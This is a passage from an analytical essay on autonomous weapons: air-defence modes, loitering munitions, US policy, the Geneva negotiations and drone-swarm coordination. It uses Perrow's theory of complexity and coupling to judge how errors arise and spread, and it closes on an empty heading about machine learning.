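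How well a second track confirms the first depends on whether their errors are independent. If two radars each mistake one friendly aircraft in 100 for a missile, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in 10,000 cases. But if the second screen repeats the first radar's track, both will be wrong once in 100 cases, a hundred times as often as a crew that treats the repeat as confirmation would expect.

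Linked batteries in automatic mode therefore belong well inside the complex, tightly coupled quadrant, close to the nuclear plant. In semi-automatic mode they are just as complex, but their coupling ranges from the middle of the chart, when a crew has minutes to decide and feels free to wait, almost to the top, where *Gettysburg* was that night.

Hawley would accept the first of these placements and probably the second. The Navy's investigators and the Defense Science Board would object that most of the faults had known remedies, such as working IFF or better training, and that the placement makes bad maintenance look unavoidable. Their objection is reasonable for *Gettysburg*, but it is weaker for the F/A-18 shot down in 2003, because the remedy for an earlier shootdown helped to cause that one.

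### What moves a defence on the chart

Switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode loosens the coupling for friendly aircraft, because a crew in doubt then does not fire. It does little to reduce complexity, as the *Gettysburg* case shows. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few ways to control it, so a crew that distrusted one classification had to interfere with the whole process. Finer settings, like those of Aegis, let a crew limit automatic fire to the tracks that look least like friendly aircraft. Such settings still would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track followed the path of a ballistic missile.

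Engagement zones separate friendly aircraft from targets in space, much as airways separate flights. A battery might fire automatically only at objects above a certain height or outside the corridors that friendly aircraft use. Zones make interactions more linear because they remove traffic that the software might misclassify. They work least well near the defended point, where they matter most, because a landing aircraft flies towards that point, as a missile does, and can't stay out of the zone. The Tornado was descending towards a defended air base, and the *Truman*'s jet towards a defended carrier.

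A hold-fire rule keeps launchers from shooting until someone lifts it, and a hold-fire order stops them after someone notices a mistake. Either one helps only if it reaches the launchers before they next fire and has a single meaning. If the Army had used one command for "prepare" and another for "you may fire", the order of 2 April would have done what the officer intended.

Independent confirmation means checking a track against a sensor with different weaknesses, as American warning officers did in 1979. A second sensor that detected no ballistic missile could have shown that the 2003 track was false. But confirmation takes time and adds connections that can also fail. A crew that depends on a data link needs to know when the link is down, and *Gettysburg*'s crew did not know when its IFF was down.

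### The case for firing automatically

All of these measures make it more likely that a real missile gets through. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports automatic modes against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together. In the earlier example, the ship has 6 seconds to decide and the operator needs 4 seconds for each check. If six missiles come over the horizon at once, the operator can approve one shot in time, and the ship does not respond to the other five. An automatic system could try to engage all six if the ship had enough interceptors ready.

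The Army's record in 2003 also supports the defenders. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and that the Defense Science Board called its performance a substantial success. Hawley counts the two shootdowns against a total of 11 engagements, so 18 per cent were attacks on friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns would be a far smaller share of all the friendly flights that passed within Patriot's range. Both figures are fair, since the first measures how often a launch was a mistake and the second measures the danger to any one pilot.

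Hawley writes that the Air Force took Patriot "out of the fight" when it insisted on approving every shot, because a ballistic missile attack is often over before a crew can request and receive approval. There were no more friendly-fire launches, but there were no more missiles to stop either, so nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened the defence.

Invented figures show how the balance between automatic and semi-automatic modes can shift. Suppose a ship sees 1,000 friendly approaches in a month. Automatic mode stops 90 per cent of missiles and wrongly fires on one in 1,000 friendly approaches, while semi-automatic mode stops 60 per cent and wrongly fires on one in 10,000.

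| Missiles fired at the ship that month | Mode | Missiles that get through | Friendly aircraft attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | Semi-automatic | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | Automatic | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Semi-automatic | 4 | 0.1 |

Against one missile, automatic mode prevents 0.3 hits on average but causes 0.9 attacks on friendly aircraft. Against ten, it prevents three hits with no increase in attacks on friendly aircraft, and a hit on a warship may kill far more people than the loss of a jet. In 2003 the coalition had many aircraft in the air and Iraq fired few missiles, so the case for automatic mode was weak by this calculation. It would be much stronger for a ship under mass attack with few friendly aircraft overhead.

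A crew could change modes as the threat changes, and the defenders' case more or less depends on this. But with each change, someone may lose track of which mode is on, as the officer at the Patriot battalion headquarters apparently did.

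## Where do loitering munitions fall?

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that flies to an area, searches for a target with a sensor, and dives on it, destroying itself. Air defences, by contrast, fire at things that come towards them. In semi-autonomous loitering munitions, a person picks the target from the camera feed. The usual example of an autonomous one is the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar transmissions.

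Radar crews who fear an attack can switch off their radar and wait for the danger to pass. A missile has only minutes to find the radar, but a Harpy can circle until the radar is back on. The time and space it needs to do this give it more chances to find the wrong radar.

### The same fault in four weapons

Scharre compares four ways of attacking radars: the American HARM missile, the Harpy, and two imaginary drones that carry missiles and return to base. Only one of the drones needs a person's approval before each shot. All four weapons could use the same seeker and targeting software, and a fault in that software could cause it to mistake some friendly or civilian radars, such as one at an airport, for enemy ones.

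HARM can barely search, so its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The fault causes damage only if one of the wrong radars is within the seeker's narrow view during the short time the seeker is active. If a missile goes astray, the crew can stop firing.

A crew launching a Harpy needs to know only roughly where enemy radars might be, so the Harpy may come across an airport radar that nobody considered at launch. Each Harpy can hit only one target, and the crew can stop launching them, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

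The drone that asks permission to attack searches just as widely. When it finds a radar, it sends a controller the location and perhaps a picture of the target and its surroundings, which Scharre says would take little bandwidth. The fault now produces mistaken requests instead of mistaken attacks. A controller who approves a mistaken request loses one missile and can refuse the next request. Scharre assumes that the controller gets enough information to make a real decision, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were shown a wrong classification and believed it.

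The drone that fires without human approval could attack one wrong radar after another until it ran out of missiles. It might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles. It could also patrol before any fighting had begun, and its software might then fire the first shot of a war. A Harpy can't patrol like this because it doesn't come back and launching it is already a decision to use force.

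Before launch, a HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar stands in the middle of a town, whereas a Harpy crew can only consider whether it is acceptable to attack radars somewhere in the area.

### Thirty-three times the exposure

HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and Harpy for more than two and a half hours, so a Harpy has about 33 times as long to encounter something that triggers the fault.

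Suppose a HARM has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting such an object during its flight. If the risk per minute is the same for both weapons, a Harpy's chance is about 3.3 per cent. If the Harpy's seeker also covers four times as much ground at any moment, its exposure is 133 times the HARM's and its chance rises to about 12 per cent.

The ratio of 33 is a rough guide. It would be higher if it counted only the part of HARM's flight when the seeker is active, and lower if the Harpy quickly found an enemy radar and stopped searching. Over an area with no friendly or civilian radars, the Harpy's extra search time adds no risk of this kind.

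The crew's knowledge also becomes more outdated the longer the weapon flies. A friendly unit driving at 30 km an hour can travel about 2 km during a HARM's flight and 75 km during a Harpy's. A crew that checks the map carefully before launch can therefore rule out most surprises for HARM but not for Harpy.

The ability to recall a weapon matters more the longer the weapon flies. Suppose a unit launches six weapons, one every ten minutes, and learns an hour after the first launch that one of them has hit a friendly radar. If the weapons are HARMs, the last one landed more than five minutes ago. If they are Harpies, five could still be searching, and the newest has 140 minutes of flight left.

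### Damage potential

Scharre calls the amount of damage a faulty weapon could do before someone corrects it, or before it stops by itself, its damage potential. It depends on:

- the hazard of the task, including the size of the warhead and the kind of target
- the time between the failure and its correction
- the speed at which the weapon attacks
- the amount of ammunition it carries, or magazine depth
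- the distance it can travel

A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. Scharre also wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all weapons of one type in use at once, because they probably share any software flaw. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one.

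Perrow's axes measure how failures arise and spread, not how much harm they do. Doubling the size of Harpy's warhead would make a mistaken attack more harmful but would not change Harpy's place on the chart.

Both ideas depend on how long a correction takes, which also determines slack. Suppose the drone that doesn't ask permission carries six missiles and fires one at a wrong radar every five minutes. If someone halts it 12 minutes after the first shot, it will have fired three missiles, and it would have fired three even if it carried twelve. Magazine depth limits the damage only if the drone runs out of missiles before someone stops it, so a commander worried about a deep magazine could either load fewer missiles or make the drone quicker to stop.

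### Is a munition flying alone loosely coupled?

There is a reasonable case that a Harpy is loosely coupled to the rest of the force, although it sounds tightly coupled because nobody can recall it after launch. It carries one warhead and sends no messages that could mislead other weapons. If it crashes, another can take its place, and a unit can launch its munitions in almost any order. By most of Perrow's six marks, it resembles the minefield when the minefield is scored on how a fault in one mine affects the others.

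Loitering munitions could be called tightly coupled because the people at the target have no slack if nobody can call off the dive. But a HARM or an artillery shell gives its victims no more time than a Harpy does, so the same argument applies to many weapons that nobody considers unusually prone to system accidents.

A better argument is that a failed munition can affect friendly forces nearby. In a footnote, Scharre credits John Borrie with the point that an autonomous weapon that has stopped responding to commands can disrupt operations without attacking anyone, which Borrie compares to an accidental minefield. Suppose a Harpy drifts towards friendly air defence batteries. Their crews switch off their radars to stay safe, perhaps for two hours, and an enemy aircraft gets through. Although the munition has hit nothing, its failure has spread to the air defences and from there to whatever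 they were protecting.

Where loitering munitions fall also depends on what counts as part of the system. CNAS, the think tank that published Scharre's paper, said in 2015 that a weapon system includes the munition, the launching platform, the sensors, the targeting process and any communications links needed for an attack. If one wrong intelligence report sends twenty Harpies to the wrong valley, all twenty attacks are mistaken even though the munitions never exchange a signal.

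The claim that loitering munitions are loosely coupled therefore holds for a single munition over an area that friendly forces have left. It is much weaker when friendly forces need to use their own radars nearby, or when a unit launches many munitions based on the same report.

### What moves a loitering munition on the chart

Designers and commanders can change most of the features that determine a loitering munition's position.

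| Choice | Main effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller search area | More linear | The munition meets fewer objects that its software could mistake for a target |
| Shorter search time | More linear | Less can change on the ground after the crew's last check |
| Narrower target class | More linear | Fewer friendly or civilian objects resemble the target |
| Recall link | Looser coupling | Someone can call off the munition after noticing a mistake |
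| Self-destruct timer | Looser coupling | The search ends even if nobody can reach the munition |
| Human approval before the dive | Looser coupling | The munition keeps circling until someone answers |

Some of these choices affect both complexity and coupling. A smaller search area can also leave a wide gap between the munition and friendly troops, which gives the troops time to react if it strays. A recall link adds a radio, codes and a second set of controls, any of which can fail or interact with something else. An enemy might also learn to imitate the recall signal.

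A recall link helps only if there is time to use it. If a munition takes 40 seconds from choosing a target to hitting it, and an operator needs 25 seconds to look at the picture and cancel, there are 15 seconds of slack. If the munition takes only 20 seconds, the operator cancels 5 seconds too late. A designer could restore the slack by making the munition circle once before every dive, but this would also give a radar crew time to switch off their radar.

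A timer is cruder but needs no radio. With a 30-minute timer on each Harpy in the earlier example, at most two would still be flying when the unit learned of its mistake, and the last would be gone 20 minutes later. But the timer would weaken the weapon, because enemy radar crews who knew about it would have to stop transmitting for only half an hour.

Human approval loosens the coupling most, but it gives up the main advantage of a weapon that works where the enemy is jamming communications.

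A single Harpy searching a remote area for one class of radar belongs on the linear side of the chart, not far from the minefield. It belongs near the middle of the complexity axis if it searches a busy region with friendly radars and an airport. Its coupling is below the middle if friendly forces are absent, but almost at the top if they are close by and nobody can recall it. A munition that waits for approval is in the lower half of the coupling axis. Air defences have to recognise missiles within seconds, but a loitering munition does not have to dive as soon as it finds a target, so its designers have more freedom to add slack.

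Scharre would probably put the Harpy nearer the top in every case, since nobody can recall or correct it in flight. Officers who use such weapons could reply that each launch is a separate decision about a single warhead, as with a missile.

### Homing on a chosen target and searching for one

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons did not exist, with a few exceptions such as the Harpy. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that by September 2026 countries were "already developing and using" weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. But news reports often use the same words for two different practices.

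In machine-vision homing, the more modest practice, a pilot flies a drone by video, picks out a vehicle and locks on to it. Software then steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the video. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that this guidance had raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The drone is semi-autonomous and belongs close to HARM on the chart, because the software works alone for only a few seconds over a small patch of ground. The lock can still slip to a neighbouring vehicle, and by then the pilot may be unable to correct it.

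Independent search is much closer to what the Harpy does. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself using AI. Ukraine has reasons to emphasise such a threat, and even if the drone has this ability, it is unclear how often Russian crews rely on it. If they do, the V2U belongs further towards the complex side than the Harpy, because vehicles seen by camera are harder to tell apart than radar signals, and machine-learned recognition adds its own errors.

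Israeli industry makes both the Harpy, which searches for targets by itself, and the related Harop, whose camera lets an operator choose a target or call off the attack. Pakistan said in May 2025 that it had shot down 25 Indian Harops. A video of a munition hitting a radar doesn't show whether a person or the software picked the target, so outsiders can rarely tell from an attack alone where the weapon belongs on the chart.

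### Limits on time and area in American policy

Limits on time and area are among the easiest ways to make a loitering munition safer, and American policy already refers to them. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A munition without a radio link can only end the engagement, so it would need something like a timer.

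The clause is meant to keep a munition within the commander's plan, but the directive sets no limit in minutes or kilometres on the plan itself. A commander who intends to search a whole province for two and a half hours can comply as fully as one who intends to search a single hill for ten minutes. Scharre (2023) also notes that the revised directive replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement.

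Human approval isn't compulsory either. The Department of Defense requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For a Harpy-like weapon, that could mean choosing the area, the time and the class of target before launch.

### The Geneva talks

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed more specific limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that in 2023 a group of government experts concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

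The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, covered nearly every choice in the table above. Under the draft, states should limit a weapon's target types, duration and area, and the number of attacks it can make on its own. They should also keep it within a defined perimeter and make sure that they can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a timer alone would satisfy the last requirement for a Harpy, even though a timer set for two hours would not protect anyone the munition attacks in the first ten minutes.

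The draft also counted a weapon as autonomous even if a person had set its target parameters, so a munition programmed to look for one class of radar would still qualify.

The final text that the experts adopted in September 2026 defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the parts to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the looser wording could cover a shifting network of sensors that only contribute to an attack. On that reading, an aircraft that reports a radar's position to a Harpy crew might be part of the weapon, which would support using the wider system boundary when judging coupling.

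Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list limits on time and area among the losses, but Austria complained that "important paragraphs" had gone, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The lost words matter for Perrow's chart because a crew that can't predict a munition's behaviour will find it hard to say which area and how much time are safe.

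The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, proposed stricter limits on targets, banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, whereas a farmhouse becomes a military objective only in some circumstances, such as when soldiers fire from it. Software might learn to recognise tanks, but it would need to understand much more about the situation to judge the farmhouse. The restriction would therefore keep weapons nearer the linear side of the chart, as well as protecting civilians.

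Several governments want to keep their freedom to choose how humans control these weapons. Russia told the September meeting that states should decide for themselves what form that control takes. Türkiye said, according to a UN transcript, that the text doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to hold more talks, with the aim of producing rules by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the members left open whether the rules would be legally binding, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the outcome as lacking any firm commitment. Meanwhile, each state decides how long and how far its munitions may search, within the general laws of war.

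## Where do drone swarms fall?

When a loitering munition flying alone mistakes something for a target, the damage is limited to what its one warhead can do. Drones in a swarm adjust to one another, so one drone's mistake can spread to the whole group. A swarm can also keep operating after losing several drones, which makes it look more loosely coupled than a single aircraft.

### Swarms and salvos

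*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) defines a swarm as robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a shared goal. Size is little help in identifying a swarm, since some experts accept two robots and others require at least 40. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but they didn't coordinate with each other because an external computer directed each one.

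Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) makes a similar distinction between salvos and swarms in the war in Ukraine. A hundred drones flying preset routes are a large salvo, even if they arrive together. They come closer to a swarm when they exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. A salvo can attack the wrong place if planners enter the wrong coordinates, but a fault in one drone doesn't spread to the others. Like the minefield when scored as a whole, a salvo is fairly linear and loosely coupled.

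Many of the flights that people call swarms were salvos.

| Flight | Drones or boats | Did they cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Perdix test, United States, 2016 | 103 | Yes, in choosing their paths |
| Light show, China, 2017 | 1,108 | Unclear |
| Uncrewed boats, China, 2018 | 56 | Apparently, in avoiding obstacles and forming shapes |
| Russian Shahed raids on Ukraine | Often hundreds | No public evidence of it |
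| Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine, June 2025 | 117 | No |
| Swarmer groups, Ukraine, since 2024 | 3 to 25 | Yes, in sharing out tasks and timing attacks |

In the Perdix test, a combat aircraft released small drones to practise surveillance. Officials had asked for a flight plan for each drone, but the drones worked out their own paths in the air. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that planners had to think in terms of "a box" of airspace instead of flight plans.

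The Chinese displays are harder to judge because a video of drones moving together doesn't show whether they are reacting to one another or following a script. The company behind the 2017 light show said its drones had independent thought, and the evidence was that a drone landed by itself when it fell out of step. Another Chinese company, Ziyan, said in 2019 that its armed helicopter drones could make coordinated strikes.

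In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine damaged Russian bomber bases with drones it had hidden deep inside Russia. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* calls the operation "swarm-like" because the drones used machine vision and autopilot software. Militarnyi says the drones did not act as a group and that the operation's intelligence was in its plan, which took 18 months to prepare.

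The clearest combat case is the software of the Ukrainian company Swarmer. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes missions in which a reconnaissance drone typically charts the route and drones carrying bombs coordinate which of them will strike and when. The company says that people approve the strikes. If so, these groups are semi-autonomous weapons that coordinate the details of an attack.

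Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainian units had flown more than 70,000 operations with the company's software, and that it had cut the crew from nine people to three. A later company statement on Business Wire puts the total above 100,000. Neither total shows how many drones flew on each mission or how often they coordinated. According to UNITED24 Media, the company says some deployments have involved more than ten drones, and it is aiming for 100. RUSI judges that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine, although live-fire trials have demonstrated them to an extent. The software company Auterion also tested a swarm system in Germany in December 2025.

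The United States is reorganising to use far more drones. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). A 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must also authorise the command.

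The memo emphasises large numbers of cheap drones, which need not form swarms. But putting scattered drone programmes under one headquarters could lead the services to share software. A flaw in that software would then affect more drones, though crews across the services could also learn about it sooner.

### Four ways to coordinate

Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm*, in War on the Rocks, orders the main methods of controlling a swarm from most to least centralised. Each method falls at a different place on Perrow's chart, at least when the failure is the loss of a drone.

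In a swarm with a **central controller**, one drone receives the operator's commands and gives every other drone its task. The operator can predict the result fairly well because all instructions take the same route. But the controller is a common-mode connection, and its loss can cripple the swarm. This makes the swarm fairly linear and tightly coupled. Designers can loosen the coupling with a succession rule, under which the drone with the lowest tail number takes over. The rule also adds an interaction. If jamming cuts the swarm in half, each half may appoint a controller, and both may send a drone after the same target.

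In a hierarchical swarm, squad leaders pass orders to the drones in their squads. Losing one leader disrupts one squad, but orders take longer to arrive as the swarm grows. This design falls near the middle of Perrow's chart on both complexity and coupling.

**Negotiation or auction.** The drones vote on a plan or bid for tasks. In a simple auction, each drone bids its distance from a target, and the lowest bid wins. If the winner crashes, the others can rerun the auction, which loosens the coupling. But every result depends on every bid. Suppose three drones are 2, 3 and 5 km from a target, and the farthest has a navigation fault that makes it bid 1 km. It wins, and may keep winning tasks it can't reach in time. Auctions therefore belong on the complex side, in the lower half of the chart.

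In some swarms, each drone follows local rules: it watches its neighbours, keeps its distance and turns when they turn, as birds do in a flock. The method needs no radio, so an enemy can't jam it, and there is no leader to lose. It is the most loosely coupled of these designs and usually the most complex.

As designers spread control among more drones, a swarm moves from the upper left of the chart, where Perrow puts dams, towards the lower right, where he puts universities. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find a matching trade-off between predictability and resilience. A real swarm can also mix control methods, such as a leader to set the route and an auction to share out targets.

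### Links and speed

Swarms differ greatly in how many communication links they have. If every drone exchanges messages directly with every other, a swarm of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so ten drones have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. If each of the hundred instead exchanges messages directly with only six others, the swarm has 100 × 6 ÷ 2 = 300 links, since each link joins two drones.

Kupriienko's idea of a swarm is at the densely connected end of the range. As Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports it, each drone has full information about all the others and can decide independently, without a leader.

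The arrangement of links also affects how fast a false target report spreads. If each drone passes the report on at its next update, its spread time is the number of hops multiplied by the update interval. The table assumes 100 drones that update every half second.

| Arrangement | Links | Hops to the last drone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 99 | 2 | 1 second |
| One lead drone and nine squad leaders with ten followers each | 99 | 4 | 2 seconds |
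| Six neighbours, in a loop | 300 | 17 | 8.5 seconds |
| Six neighbours, at random | 300 | About 4 | About 2 seconds |
| Every drone to every other | 4,950 | 1 | Half a second |

In the loop, each drone links to the three ahead of it and the three behind. A report moves at most three places per hop, so it needs 17 hops to reach the farthest drone, 50 places away. With random links, the report reaches up to six drones in the first hop and up to 30 more in the second, so it crosses the swarm much sooner.

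The operator of the imaginary patrol boats needed 12 seconds to check a picture and cancel an attack. That is too slow for any of these swarms, because even the loop has −3.5 seconds of slack for stopping the report. If the drones in the loop shared target reports only every two seconds, the report would take 34 seconds and the operator would have 22 seconds of slack. The drones could still exchange positions every half second to avoid collisions.

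These times assume that each drone accepts a single report as true. Other rules reduce the effect of a false report. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes robots that repeatedly average their data with their neighbours' until all of them approach the average for the whole network. If one drone in a hundred wrongly reports a target and the rest report none, the average is 1 per cent, which should not trigger an attack.

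### Behaviour that nobody programmed

A count of links shows how many routes an interaction could take, but not what the drones do with the information. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call group behaviour emergent when it arises from interactions between robots and isn't readily explained by the rules for one robot. The shape of a bird flock is emergent in the same way, since no bird has a plan of it.

Designers want some emergent behaviour, because it can solve problems that are hard to solve with explicit instructions. Some experts call emergent behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think they can predict simple patterns but not details. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out a group's behaviour from the rules for its members.

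Adding more robots that follow the same rules can make a swarm perform worse. In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) simulated warehouse robots that searched for items and delivered them. In 500 seconds, 10 robots delivered 18 items and 100 delivered 74, but 150 delivered only 69, presumably because they got in one another's way.

Testing can't cover every case either. As with a refinery's valves, the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred drones, each either searching or attacking, have more than 10^30 possible combinations. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) notes that the same growth makes mathematical proof difficult, and that a property proved for one number of robots may not hold if a robot joins or leaves. A swarm that follows local rules over 300 links may therefore be harder to understand than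 a fully linked swarm of the same size that only exchanges positions.

### When a swarm loses a drone

The argument that drone swarms are loosely coupled depends on their having spare drones. A swarm of similar drones has slack in equipment, easy substitutions and several ways to reach its goal, all of which Perrow counts as signs of loose coupling.

Experiments partly support this. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), real robots replaced failed ones, including the one acting as the swarm's "brain". Swarms also reorganised themselves after losing up to two-thirds of their robots. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), simulated rescue robots redivided the work of searching, relaying and responding after some of them failed.

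*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots, with motor and sensor faults in up to 60 per cent of the robots. The swarms coped unless too few working robots remained or working ones depended on a faulty one. Robots that got stuck in a corridor blocked the rest, but robots that failed outside it reduced the traffic, so the others moved faster.

Swarmer's small groups may meet both exceptions. A group of three has little redundancy, and if only one of its drones does reconnaissance, the other two depend on it. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020) cites research in which larger swarms were less robust than smaller ones, so adding drones does not always help.

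A drone that partly fails can do more harm to a swarm than one that crashes. In a study of robot swarms, one robot's wheels didn't turn, but everything else on it worked. The other robots kept trying to stay with it, which held the whole swarm in place.

Milner and colleagues propose testing a swarm's robustness by comparing the share of robots that fail with the share of performance the swarm loses. If 2 robots out of 20 fail and performance drops by 6 per cent, the swarm is robust, because the loss is smaller than the 10 per cent of robots that failed. If performance drops by 30 per cent, the failure has spread to working robots. They insist on testing each kind of failure separately, since one kind may be disastrous for the swarm even if it affects a single robot, while another may barely matter even if it affects many.

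In their warehouse, a robot in the delivery area broadcasts a timer set to zero, and the timer rises after the robot leaves. Robots carrying the requested item head for the neighbour with the lowest timer. A robot with a flat battery would stop contributing, but one that wrongly kept broadcasting zero could send the others to the wrong place.

### When a swarm shares a mistake

The case for tight coupling concerns this second kind of failure. *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated swarms of 300 to 500 drones, each linked to ten neighbours. Hostile drones sent false reports, and honest drones adjusted their reports to agree with their neighbours'. Each misled drone then helped to mislead others. Under a strong attack, the share of honest drones that were misled rose quickly from zero to about 60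 per cent.

A fusion centre combined all the drones' reports into one judgement. Its accuracy fell towards zero when it assumed that honest drones err independently and at a fixed rate. When it predicted how many drones had been misled and corrected for them, it stayed almost perfectly accurate, even though most honest drones were sending wrong reports.

Enemies caused these errors, so the simulation doesn't show how often an accident would have the same effect. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates when false information can overtake the majority. In the paper's model, this happens only if hostile drones falsify their reports more than half the time. A sensor that errs now and then would fall short of that threshold, but one that consistently mistakes a certain kind of bus for a tank could exceed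 it whenever such a bus appears. The calculation applies to drones that imitate their neighbours and doesn't cover swarms that simply average their readings.

A swarm can also reach a wrong answer without an enemy deceiving it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes how searching agents can agree closely with one another while settling on the wrong answer. An operator who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would then be most confident when the swarm was wrong.

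One cause is double counting, as when the imaginary patrol boats treated their own reports as new confirmation. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) calls this "rumor propagation." *State Estimation* (2026) works through a case in which two agents pass a single estimate back and forth until its calculated uncertainty falls to zero.

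Suppose a drone locates a lorry with a typical error of 100 metres and sends the position to a second drone that hasn't seen the lorry. If the two drones then repeatedly combine their estimates as if they were independent measurements, each exchange divides the calculated error by about 1.4. After ten exchanges, or five seconds at the earlier rate, the drones calculate an error of 3 metres. The actual typical error is still 100 metres, because both estimates come from the first drone's measurement.

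### One swarm, two scores

Two careful analysts could disagree about how tightly coupled the same swarm is if they consider different failures. Suppose a hundred drones share targets and attack without approval. If one crashes, the coupling looks loose because 99 remain. But the coupling is tight if one reports a school as a barracks and the others accept the report, because all of them may attack the school within seconds, and the spare drones that compensate for a crash make this failure worse.

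A large swarm whose drones share only their positions belongs in the complex, loosely coupled quadrant, near universities. If the drones also share targets and attack without approval, the swarm belongs well inside the complex, tightly coupled quadrant. It is then about as tightly coupled as linked air defence batteries in automatic mode, and perhaps more complex. A group of three drones whose operator approves each strike is near the middle on complexity. It is loosely coupled for target errors if the operator has time to check each target, but more tightly coupled for the loss of its only reconnaissance drone.

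Scharre would probably dispute the second placement, since he called decentralised swarms inherently robust and adaptive. But he was discussing losses and jamming, and he conceded that such swarms could be harder to control. Ren and colleagues could object that a well-designed correction stops a false report from deciding the outcome, but their method helps only if the drones wait for the fusion centre's judgement before they attack.

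### Smaller groups and slower sharing

Dividing a swarm into separate groups reduces the number of links and limits how far an error can spread. A single swarm of 100 fully linked drones has 4,950 links, while ten groups of ten have 450 in total, and a false report reaches only ten drones unless someone passes it on. But a small group has fewer spare drones, and a flaw in the software they all use would still affect every group.

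Designers can also keep one large group and remove links. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, published an argument against connecting every drone to every other, partly because units can come to rely too heavily on the flow of data. Removing links slows the spread of both false reports and corrections. In the loop of 100 drones, an order to stop would also take 8.5 seconds to reach the last drone if it travelled from neighbour to neighbour. The operator should therefore broadcast the order to all the drones at once, although this works only if their radios are working.

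Confirming a target before a drone shares it can catch an error before it spreads. Suppose ten drones look at the same lorry and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking it for a missile launcher. If one report is enough, the chance of a false target is about 1 in 100, ten times the chance for one drone. If two drones must agree and their errors are independent, there are 45 possible pairs and the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. As with radars that share an error, a second report adds nothing if the same software flaw makes every drone misread the lorry.

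Drones can also express less certainty when they share beliefs. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (2026) simulated agents that combined their beliefs into vaguer ones. With moderate vagueness, the group held mixed opinions for a while and then agreed on the truth, but with too much it never settled. Vagueness could also slow a group in which most members were right from the start, so it is a poor choice when drones have only seconds to act and good reason to trust their sensors.

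A cap on attacks limits the damage when the other measures fail. If at most two drones may attack based on one report before the operator renews permission, a false report causes two mistaken attacks instead of a hundred. The same cap would spoil a raid on an air defence battery, which depends on sending more drones than the defenders can shoot down. A commander could set the cap high for a known battery in open country and low near a town.

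## What does machine learning add to a weapon's complexity?

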